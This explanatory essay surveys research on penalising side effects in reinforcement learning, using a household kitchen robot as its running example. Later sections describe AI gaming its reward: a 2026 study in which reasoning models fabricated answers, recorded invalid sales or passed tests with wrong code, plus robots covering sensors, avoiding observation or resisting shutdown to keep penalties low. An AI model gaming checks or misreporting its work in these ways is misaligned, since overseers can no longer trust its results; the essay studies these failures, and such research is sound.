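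With γ below 1, moving the box would incur a small penalty because putting it back takes time. If putting it back takes five steps and γ is 0.99, the reachability of the eight states with the box in its old place falls by at most 0.049, so the average over all 16 states falls by at most 0.025.

The paper tested the measure in a grid world where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. Pushing the box down into a corner is quicker, but the agent can never get it out again. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. Either push makes the exact starting state unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. With the all-or-nothing penalty, the agent pushed the box into the corner under every baseline. With relative reachability, it learned to push the box to the right.

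The measure still doesn't reflect the size of a loss well. With two vases in the passage instead of one, breaking the first incurs a penalty of 0.5, but breaking the second adds only 0.25 because half of the states are already unreachable. With a hundred vases, smashing all of them would incur less than twice the penalty for smashing one. Striking a match would also incur 0.5, because a burnt match can't be restored. The paper suggested giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, so that losing a vase could matter more than losing a match.

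Computing the average is a bigger obstacle, because a kitchen with two hundred objects that can each be whole or broken has 2²⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁶⁰. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* describes the exact measure as impractical beyond grid worlds and proposes using a set of representative states.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

People usually care about what they can do in a kitchen, such as having breakfast, more than about its exact state. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore proposed attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the robot several auxiliary goals besides its errand. The robot doesn't pursue them, but it loses reward for any action that changes how well it could:

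> penalty = sum of |Q(action) − Q(nothing)| ÷ sum of Q(nothing)

> reward = task reward − λ × penalty

Both sums run over the auxiliary goals. Q(action) is the total discounted reward the robot could earn on one of those goals if it took the action now and then did its best at that goal. Q(nothing) is the total it could earn if it did nothing for one step and then did its best at that goal. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty the same if the designer doubles all the auxiliary rewards.

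Here is the calculation with invented numbers for three auxiliary goals:

| Auxiliary goal | Q if the robot does nothing | Q if it slides the cereal box aside | Q if it breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Serve cereal | 7 | 6.8 | 7 |
| Sweep the floor | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Penalty before multiplying by λ | 0 | 0.2 ÷ 20 = 0.01 | 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4 |

The shards from a broken vase add to the penalty for breaking it because they make sweeping harder. The designer didn't have to think of shards, since the goal of a clean floor already covers them.

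More surprisingly, the goals don't have to make sense. Turner and colleagues generated them by giving each state of a small grid world a random reward. In a version of the box test, five of these goals were enough to keep the agent from trapping the box in the corner. They attributed this to a correlation between goals, since an agent that traps a box or breaks a tool becomes worse at many things at once.

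In a real home, few random goals would involve the vase. Turner and colleagues speculated that a small number of goals related to the robot's work would be enough. They imagined training a robot first to handle vases, then to clean, and then to operate equipment, with the penalty based on all these skills. The designer would list skills instead of objects. One skill can protect many objects, so the list could be shorter, but objects that only a forgotten skill would protect would be left unprotected.

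Their penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, a robot could avoid being switched off without penalty, because staying on only increases what it can do. But according to *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, counting gains also gives the robot less freedom to make useful changes. Repairing a broken drawer would incur a penalty, because the robot could then do more with the drawer.

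The formula also limits how large λ can be in these tests. Reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer earn anything on any auxiliary goal, and the penalty before multiplying by λ was 1. The reward for reaching the goal was also 1, so finishing the task scored 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, that score was negative and the agent never finished. A kitchen robot that switched itself off after each task would have the same problem.

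Turner and colleagues compared their method with relative reachability in five grid worlds. Their method passed all five tests, and relative reachability passed three. But they attributed the difference to the baseline and to counting gains, and expected relative reachability to pass all five with the same two choices. The results therefore don't show that goals are a better unit than states.

### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

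Krakovna and colleagues started from the reason side effects matter, which is that people will want other things from the same kitchen later. Their future-task method adds a reward for being able to do those things. At the end of an errand, the extra reward is:

> future-task reward = β × sum over possible tasks i of F(i) × γⁿ

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and n is the number of steps the robot would then need to finish it. If the robot can't do the task, the method replaces γⁿ with 0. The number β sets how much later tasks matter compared with the current one. At earlier steps, the method multiplies the same sum by 1 − γ, as if the errand might end at any moment.

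Suppose the next task is equally likely to be arranging flowers, which takes 20 steps, or serving cereal, which takes 10. With γ at 0.99 and β at 4, the robot earns an extra 3.44 if it ends the mug errand with everything in place, 3.36 if it has left the cereal box where serving takes five steps longer, and 1.81 if it has broken the vase.

On its own, this reward would encourage interference, since the robot could earn more by keeping the resident away from the cereal. The full method therefore also calculates how many steps each task would take from the baseline room, and uses the larger of the two numbers as n. If the cereal would have been gone anyway, the robot gains nothing by saving it. Without chance events, this gives the robot the same incentives as relative reachability.

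Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds with a vase, with the box and corner, and with two or three boxes that stood between the agent and some coins. Collecting a coin was irreversible, as breaking an egg is. The table gives the average number of side effects per run:

| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
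| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, calculated exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| For future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return helped only when the task required no irreversible actions. The neural network made the future-task method usable in the largest world, but the agent still trapped about one box in three. It used a small network and sampled ten future tasks at a time, so a larger network would probably do better.

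### SafeLife

Those worlds are tiny. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner and colleagues, uses a harder test called SafeLife, a set of game worlds with billions of possible states. Each world is a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked squares or for removing red cells. Fragile green patterns stand in its way, and the task reward doesn't depend on them, just as the reward for the mug doesn't depend on the vase. Just walking up to one can set off a chain of changes.

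The researchers used a single auxiliary goal with no obvious meaning. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do this from any position, and then 3.9 million steps learning the real task with the penalty. During this last stage, the researchers gradually raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1, because a high λ at the start would have led the agent to do nothing.

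They measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of a run with how they would have been without the agent. The results below are relative to an agent trained by the same method without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Create patterns, with more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create patterns, while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
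| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

One arbitrary goal could protect patterns it was not designed to protect, and on two tasks the agent even earned more reward. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty happened to guide learning as well as limit damage. How much the penalty reduces side effects is uncertain, because in a separate set of runs on the easy version, the same settings left just over half of them instead of 28%.

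In the main comparison, the researchers also tested each agent in the eight worlds it had trained in, which is like testing a household robot only in kitchens it knows. Side effects tended to increase when agents trained on more worlds. But the penalised agents still caused fewer side effects than the unpenalised ones, even when every run took place in a new world.

A cruder penalty, on the number of cells that differed from their starting state, competed well with the auxiliary goal on the three tasks where nothing changed on its own. It prevented more side effects on two of them, though its agents earned less reward on all three. When new cells appeared at random, its agents wandered and usually earned nothing. This suggests that a penalty on displacement may be good enough for an empty kitchen, and that the case for measuring options is stronger in a kitchen with a resident and a cat.

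Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one, the opposite of the result in the small grid worlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an article from a company that makes tools for tracking machine-learning experiments, describes a separate sweep of penalty weights in SafeLife. On the task of creating patterns while new cells appear, agents could get moderately high reward or low side effects, but no weight produced both. The article combined the two, along with speed, into one score:

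> score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − steps ÷ 1,000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0, and every agent in the sweep scored below 0. If reward and side effects are both measured as fractions of their maximum, an agent that completes the whole task in 500 steps scores above 0 only if its side effects stay below about 44%.

This is compatible with Turner and colleagues' best result on the same task, because they compared their agent with an unpenalised one, and an agent that does 39% of the damage can still do more harm than good. Weights & Biases did not specify how the penalty measured side effects, so the sweep is better evidence about tuning a penalty's weight than about penalising lost options.

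On the pattern-removal task, the weight made little difference until it reached about 0.35. Performance then dropped quickly, and side effects fell to near zero only after the agent had stopped attempting the task. In the navigation tasks, agents had to reach an exit by crossing a region of either fragile green patterns or yellow ones that soon recover. They did not learn to choose the yellow region reliably at any weight.

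Lindner and colleagues had warned that lowering λ in steps from a high value might change an agent directly from idle to unsafe. The sudden change at 0.35 shows how that could happen. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* is a recent response that adjusts λ during use to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target.

### Planning when the robot knows what its actions do

All of these agents had to learn which options they were losing. A robot with an exact model of its surroundings can calculate which options it would lose before it moves. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, a 2022 paper by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, shows how to do this for planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Their model describes the world as a list of facts, such as "the vase is whole", and specifies which facts each action changes.

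They also changed whose options count. In their example, a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf can still reach it, but a shorter person can't. A penalty on the robot's own options would miss this, so Klassen and colleagues gave the planner a set of goals that others might pursue afterwards:

> penalty = sum of the weights of the goals that someone could have reached before the robot acted but can't reach afterwards

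To minimise this penalty, the planner first finds a way to complete the robot's own task. Then, for each of the other goals, it starts from the state the robot left behind and either finds a way for the person concerned to reach the goal or incurs the penalty for it. The best overall plan has the lowest total penalty.

In one test, a robot truck had to reach a factory, and it left oil that animals could not cross on every square it touched. The direct route cut a beaver and a raccoon off from all three of their possible goals. The truck could clean three squares, and by choosing the right ones it left two of the goals within reach.

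Klassen and colleagues also built versions of the planner that minimised the number of changed facts or the number of specific plans the robot disrupted. A robot can disrupt a plan without making its goal impossible, for example by blocking the resident's usual path to the fridge. Added up over their ten distinct test problems, the results were:

| What the planner minimised | Later plans disrupted, out of 52 | Later goals made impossible, out of 27 |
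|---|---|---|
| No side effects | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 33 | 4 |
| Disrupted plans | 11 | not reported |
| Goals made impossible | not reported | 1 |

Minimising changed facts helped only a little. In one problem, it ruled out a goal that was still achievable after the ordinary plan, because a plan can change very few facts and still change one that the goal depends on. A penalty on displacement has the same weakness.

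The calculation is slow. The ordinary planner took at most half a second, but planning that protected other people's goals took 14 to 97 seconds. In one problem, adding two irrelevant duplicates of each object increased the preparation time from under a second to more than 48 seconds. Klassen and colleagues expected that better programming could reduce this. Their method also assumes that people act only after the robot has finished, which suits roommates who take turns cooking better than a resident who walks in while the robot is working.

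### The need for a model of the house

Lindner and colleagues pointed out that predicting delayed damage requires a simulator or a model. They also criticised the usual assumption that the robot does nothing after its next action. Their example is a robot that jumps and can't plan its landing. Similarly, a kitchen robot that started pouring tea would incur a penalty for flooding the table, because the prediction would assume it never stopped pouring. They suggested predicting what the robot would actually do next.

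Learning the values directly, as the SafeLife agents did, requires no model but can miss slow damage. Suppose the robot leaves the tap running and drives away. At each step, it could still turn back in time, so it loses hardly any options compared with standing still for that step. Once the flood is unavoidable, standing still would not prevent it either. In *Conservative Agency*, the version that learned without a model failed a test of this kind, while the version with a perfect model passed.

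Better models may weaken this objection. For example, a video model like SafeDojo's might be able to predict lost options. Nobody seems to have tried this in a home, and a model trained without examples of overflowing sinks may not predict that a sink will overflow.

### Which options, and whose

Lindner and colleagues also object that these methods measure how much change the robot causes, regardless of whether the change is bad. They imagined an AI system that runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing λ would not help, because the penalty ranks the two reactions the wrong way round.

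Auxiliary goals can correct the ranking if the designer picks goals that toxic waste would hinder. But choosing them well for every situation brings back the problem of specifying what people want. Klassen and colleagues partly addressed this by weighting each goal by the probability that somebody will want it next. A household robot could estimate those probabilities from past requests. It would learn that the resident wants breakfast every morning but might learn nothing about the heirloom vase that nobody uses.

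Another common criticism is that these methods protect the robot's own options rather than people's. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this criticism of both attainable utility preservation and the future-task method. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead proposes a robot that preserves people's power to pursue their goals. It suggests that the robot's model should include a chance that the robot breaks down, so that people don't come to depend on it too much. A resident who can reach the mugs only by asking the robot still has the option in one sense, but would lose it if the robot failed.

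### Reversible changes that people still mind

Suppose the robot moves the resident's reading glasses from the bedside table to a kitchen drawer. It can put them back in a minute, so it has lost almost no options, but the resident may spend the evening looking for them. Switching on the bedroom light at 3 a.m. may wake the resident, yet it is even easier to reverse. A penalty based on reachability will be close to zero in both cases, and raising λ enough to prevent these actions would also make the robot avoid ordinary chores.

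Klassen and colleagues' measure of disrupted plans would cover the glasses. The resident can still achieve the goal of reading, but the usual plan, which starts with reaching for the bedside table, no longer works. The measure would not cover the light unless sleeping through the night counted as a plan. Some harms don't involve options at all. For example, the robot could read a private letter aloud to a visitor without changing anything in the room.

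Lindner and colleagues suggested instead treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. The robot could ask before doing anything that would remove many options, and it would ask rarely enough not to annoy people. But it would not ask about the glasses or the light, because the penalty for those is low.

### Few uses on robots or software agents

Most of the experiments were run in grid worlds before 2023, and nobody seems to have published a test of a lost-options penalty on a physical household robot. The robot training methods of 2025 and 2026 described earlier mostly penalise named hazards, such as collisions. These are easier to measure, and penalising them doesn't require the robot to estimate how well it could do dozens of other tasks.

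*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* is one of the few works on language-model agents that build directly on the penalty for lost options. Developers more often use a simpler version of the same idea. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. It also describes a standard for connecting agents to software, which lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels are easy to check, but somebody has to write them, as with the permitted list, and the standard treats them only as advice.

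### The kitchen cases compared

The table below shows the values of three penalties, before multiplication by λ, for cases from the kitchen. The contact penalty adds one for each unlisted object the robot touches, and its list includes the cereal box and the tap. The displacement penalty adds up how far objects other than the mug are from where they started. The lost-options penalty is relative reachability with γ at 1. It compares the robot's own options with those it would have if it had never acted.

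| What happens | Contact | Displacement | Lost options |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot moves the cereal box aside | 0 | 30 cm | none |
| It brushes against the vase | 1 | 0 cm | none |
| It breaks the vase | 1 | 40 cm | large |
| It slides a chair aside | 1 | 60 cm | none |
| It cracks a glass cabinet door | 1 | 0 cm | large, if the model distinguishes cracked glass from whole |
| It knocks the keys behind the fridge | 1 | 100 cm | large, if it can't get them out |
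| It puts the resident's glasses in a drawer | 1 | 500 cm | none |
| It leaves the tap running and the sink overflows | 0 | 0 cm | large, if the water does lasting damage |
| It turns off the hob under a pot that is boiling over | 1 | 0 cm | none |
| It frightens the cat without touching it | 0 | 300 cm | none |
| It puts the mug on a shelf that only it can reach | 0 | 0 cm | none, but large if the resident's options count |
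| The resident moves a chair | 0 | 60 cm | none |

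## Whether the design would hold for a more capable robot

A robot that could measure its lost options would need to predict a good deal about the house. Better prediction would also change how a contact penalty works, because the proposal can be read in two ways. The penalty can be a training signal that gives the robot careful habits before it enters a home, where nobody calculates the penalty. Or it can be part of the goal the robot uses to plan at home, where it would predict the reward and penalty for several ways of doing an errand and pick the one with the highest score.

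| Situation | Penalty as a training signal | Penalty as a planning goal |
|---|---|---|
| The designer changes the permitted list | the robot needs more training | the robot's next plan takes account of it |
| The kitchen is unlike the training rooms | the habits may not fit | the plan works if the predictions are right |
| The penalty has a gap | the robot exploits it if training found it | the robot may discover it in the home |

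### Habits from the training rooms

Alex Turner, who devised whitelisting, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training by reward does not usually produce a system whose goal is reward. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led up to it, such as reaching for rubbish that appears in the middle of the camera image. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, it has no habit of going after the button, because no press has strengthened one.

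Turner argued that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for high reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training rooms, training also selects for going to red objects. This was his reply to the usual objection that training selects for high reward and so must produce systems that pursue reward. He compared training to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care mainly about that.

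If he is right, a robot trained with a contact penalty probably won't look for ways to tamper with its touch sensors. But it may have learned a habit that only happened to keep the penalty low in training. Suppose that in every training kitchen the vase stood against a wall. The robot could have learned to keep away from unlisted objects, or just to drive down the middle of the passage. Both habits kept the penalty at zero, so no value of λ could have favoured one over the other. In a home where the vase stands in the middle of the passage, only the first habit protects the vase. The remedy is to vary the training rooms, but the designer has to guess which differences will matter.

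The earlier kitchen experiments suggest that careful habits partly carry over. When Ni and colleagues tested their robots in new simulated kitchens, staged training with the penalty still raised the share of undisturbed deliveries.

Turner's essay makes its case by argument, without experiments. In 2023 he added a note that it concerns methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a model of what actions lead to. He also wrote that he had not analysed systems that start from a language model, as many newer robots do. A language model's training text includes discussion of rewards and penalties, so a robot built on one may have thoughts about reward before its first errand, and training could strengthen them.

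A robot can also exploit a gap in the penalty without wanting a high score. The Roomba that drove backwards needed only a habit of reversing. The advantage of treating the penalty as a training signal is that such habits form during training, when the designer has a chance to notice them.

### Planning against the penalty

Turner acknowledged that some learning methods, in theory, always reach the policy with the highest reward. They work out a value for every situation, so the system learns to pursue a large reward however far away it is. He argued that this doesn't apply to real robots, because a robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself. But a robot with a good model of the house can simulate actions without taking them, so the theory seems to become more relevant as the model improves.

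A more capable planner could avoid the penalty by using a robot vacuum to touch things, or by causing a cereal box to fall a minute later, after scoring has ended. Whether it would also tamper with its sensors depends on which predictions are used to score its plans. If the score comes from predicted sensor readings, throwing a towel over the robot's touch-sensitive skin scores as well as driving carefully. The towel makes no difference if the score comes from the predicted positions of the robot and objects such as a vase. The designer should therefore prefer predicted positions, although the robot then needs an accurate model of the room.

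A simplified calculation shows why more planning makes gaps more dangerous. Suppose one possible plan in 1,000 exploits a gap and outscores every honest plan, and the robot picks the best of the plans it considers, which it draws at random. The table gives the chance that it picks an exploit, before and after the designer closes nine gaps in ten:

| Plans considered | 1 in 1,000 is an exploit | 1 in 10,000 is an exploit |
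|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If a robot drew its candidate plans at random, closing nine in ten of the gaps in the contact penalty would make it safer only until it could consider ten times as many plans. Real planners search more selectively, and a good one would probably find the remaining gaps sooner.

### Demski's objection to whitelisting

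Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made a general version of this argument in the comments under *Worrying about the Vase*. He understood Turner to claim that whitelisting helps with housecleaning robots but not obviously with a superintelligent system, and he thought it would probably stop helping somewhere between the two.

One of his premises was that a safeguard should not spoil an AI that already behaves well. Whitelisting fails this test because the agent also tries to stop other people from changing things, which Demski considered its most damning flaw. Turner agreed that the problem was serious and had discussed it in the post. But he thought that in a world containing only the agent, whitelisting came close to what people want at any level of capability. He thought it failed because it ignores other people's freedom to act.

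The contact penalty does better on this test but doesn't pass. A well-behaved robot that acquires the penalty will still let the resident eat apples. But if the resident stumbles, the robot should put out an arm, and the penalty now discourages that because people are not on the permitted list.

Demski's other technical premise was that, under whitelisting or any similar measure, strong optimisation would find clever, unwanted ways to keep the measured impact low. If the penalty covers only immediate effects, the agent has no incentive to stop the vases falling after it has finished, but if it covers later effects, the agent may try to hold everything still. Demski added that the agent could lower its penalty by learning as little as possible, because whitelisting measures changes in the agent's beliefs about each object. A kitchen robot might bump the vase and then avoid looking at it.

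Turner had noticed the incentive not to learn. He saw it as part of the wider problem of making agents want to know what the world is like, and thought that combining the penalty with the task reward would help. Demski also suggested that an agent already sure it would break the vase would receive no penalty for breaking it, because its beliefs would not change. Turner replied, and Demski agreed, that the method compares the agent's beliefs about the vase at one step with its beliefs at the next, so the change from whole to broken is penalized however confidently the agent expected it.

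A penalty on side effects can also stop an agent from exploiting flaws in the task reward. In Turner's example, an agent with a can of blue paint has to find the shortest path of blue tiles. An ordinary agent might paint red tiles blue, but whitelisting would penalise that change. For a strong planner, adding a penalty therefore removes some exploits and introduces others, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

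### Reasoning models that game their instructions

Recent evidence on Demski's second technical premise comes from language models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) reports tests in eight settings where an unwanted action would score well. In one, the model had to complete several written tasks, but the file for one of them was empty, and the checking program looked only for an answer in the right format. The model gamed the test if it made up an answer without reporting the problem. In another, it could reach a sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. Two coding settings included a test that code could pass only by producing the wrong output.

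Every leading model gamed at least some runs in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models to see what training contributes. Each pair was a model before and after reinforcement learning that taught it to reason. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms, so a model that gamed 10% of runs before this training would game between 13% and 27% after it. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models.

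Averaged over the models, the rate of gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. All the models had trained on mathematics and coding problems, so gaming increased most in tasks like those in training. It also spread to unfamiliar tasks, as one would expect if training had built up habits of gaming. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't see how the leading models were trained, so they couldn't tell how much of those models' gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning that training teaches. Part of the increase also reflects greater ability, because some of the earlier models in the pairs made too little progress on the harder tasks to game them.

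Letting a model think for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it. These results only slightly support the idea that a model finds more exploits when it searches more while deciding how to act.

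The researchers also tried two remedies that need no retraining. One let the model opt out if the task was impossible. In the setting with the empty file, this brought the rate down to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model, but it worked less well on the coding tasks. Across the three settings with impossible tasks, it helped the OpenAI and xAI models a lot but did not help the others.

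The other remedy was to tell the model not to use the particular exploit. This lowered the rate of gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell only a little in the coding ones. Like a forbidden list, this remedy depends on knowing the exploits in advance. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues pointed out that nobody would know them all in real use, so such instructions would probably help less there.

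None of the eight settings involved a robot, so the figures can't predict how often a robot arm would game a contact penalty. The models received written descriptions of their tasks and often of the scoring, whereas a network that turns images into movements may never receive a description of its penalty. The leading models also date from 2025, and newer ones may game their scoring more or less often.

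The study is more relevant to a robot that uses a language model to plan its errands. Suppose the instructions forbid touching unlisted objects and the unlisted cereal box is in the way of the mug. The planner might record the box as permitted, as some models in the study recorded invalid sales. A simple precaution would be to let the robot stop and report that it can't reach the mug without touching the box, though the study suggests this won't work equally well with every model.

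### Success with vases as false reassurance

Demski's remaining premise was that research could make AI more dangerous if it kept today's systems from breaking vases but failed for very intelligent ones, and the people who applied it believed they had been careful enough. He also worried that such research might draw money away from work on catastrophic risks, because outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart.

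Turner didn't expect DeepMind to add whitelisting to a powerful system and consider the job done. He hoped that people working on near-term safety would pursue his method until it failed and see that the problem was deeper than they had thought. He also argued that Demski's objection would count against almost any research that didn't solve a major problem in one go.

Demski agreed that research has to proceed in steps. He said he had reacted mainly to one line, in which Turner said he was fairly confident that whitelisting contributes to safety in the short to medium term. He would not have objected to the same work presented as an interesting idea that doesn't work. Later he apologised for antagonising a newcomer to the field with his tone, and Turner accepted, saying he had been glad of the detailed criticism. Demski did not withdraw his objections about interference and strong optimisation.

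A robot manufacturer could make a smaller version of the mistake Demski described. If its robot completes 10,000 test errands without breaking anything, that only rules out a breakage rate above about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Across 10,000 homes that each ask for 20 errands a day, that rate would still allow about 60 breakages a day. If an update then gives the robot a better planner, the manufacturer would have to run the tests again even if the list and the penalty weight are unchanged, because the new planner considers plans that the old one never did.

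### Does low impact have a simple core?

A more ambitious hope is that a capable robot could learn what "low impact" means and so need no list. "Do the job and change little else" might be a single idea simple enough to learn from a manageable number of examples. Krakovna argued for a general heuristic of this kind on AXRP, where she said that many of the catastrophes people fear from advanced AI can be seen as side effects. Her example was a system that turns the earth into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible.

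One difficulty is that the same physical change can be trivial or serious. Krakovna described an example from Stuart Armstrong in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This doesn't matter if the water was ordinary, but it may matter a great deal if the water was special. In the kitchen, a robot might tip a glass of water into the sink without knowing that the glass held the resident's contact lenses.

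Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the problem of distant effects. A butterfly flapping its wings might change the weather everywhere a year later, and that shouldn't count as a side effect, but deliberately steering a hurricane into a city should. This problem grows with the robot's abilities. A robot with a crude model of the world predicts that opening the fridge changes only the fridge, but one that traces consequences much further might conclude that every action eventually changes almost everything. All its plans would then have roughly the same penalty, so the penalty would no longer influence its choices. A contact penalty avoids this because the number of objects a robot touches doesn't grow when its predictions improve.

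Krakovna didn't think it mattered much that a useful measure of impact would need some information about human preferences. Preferences could determine which features of the world the measure includes, or how much weight it gives each lost option. She was unsure whether providing that information would be any easier than teaching a system human values outright. But she thought a reward with a separate part for low impact might be easier for people to inspect. A permitted list is also easier to inspect, since a resident can read it.

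### Errands with large effects

Even a perfect measure of low impact would be little help with tasks that are meant to change a lot. A commenter on *Worrying about the Vase* gave "make money" and "win this war" as examples. An AI that makes money has to affect other people, and it needs detailed knowledge of human values to tell good ways of doing so from bad ones. The commenter argued that an AI with that knowledge could also use it on simple tasks, so it would not need a separate method for avoiding side effects.

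A household example would be "clear out my late mother's flat". Nearly everything in the flat would be on the permitted list, so the contact penalty would be close to zero whatever the robot did. The robot would have to know that the old letters matter and the old newspapers probably don't. A robot that understood this would also understand that it shouldn't break the vase when fetching a mug.

Another commenter suggested that a system could list the effects of its plan, check whether they seemed acceptable, and confirm that it had left no effects unexplained. The first commenter doubted that this check could work without a full account of human values, since it would have to approve of selling useful gadgets but not gadgets that might catch fire. The second commenter preferred to set specific military objectives for a war. The household equivalent would be to divide the clear-out into narrow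 errands, such as packing the books, and let a relative decide about the letters.

Turner replied that nobody may know whether an AI has learned human values correctly, so a limit on impact is an extra precaution, like an off switch. He also argued that very large side effects tend to come with extreme plans, so a penalty on impact limits the damage if the AI's values are slightly wrong. The commenter took him to mean that the penalty is a second line of defence, but noted that other introductions to the subject treat low impact as the main one. The commenter also kept asking whether limiting impact could work for tasks such as making money or winning a war.

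Turner's reply is a good argument for keeping a contact penalty on a capable robot, as long as the penalty and the robot's understanding of human values fail in different situations. Suppose the robot misunderstands what people want on one errand in 1,000, and the penalty prevents the resulting damage nine times in ten. If the failures are independent, damage occurs on one errand in 10,000. But if both rely on the same vision software, and it mistakes the vase for the cereal box, neither will protect the vase.
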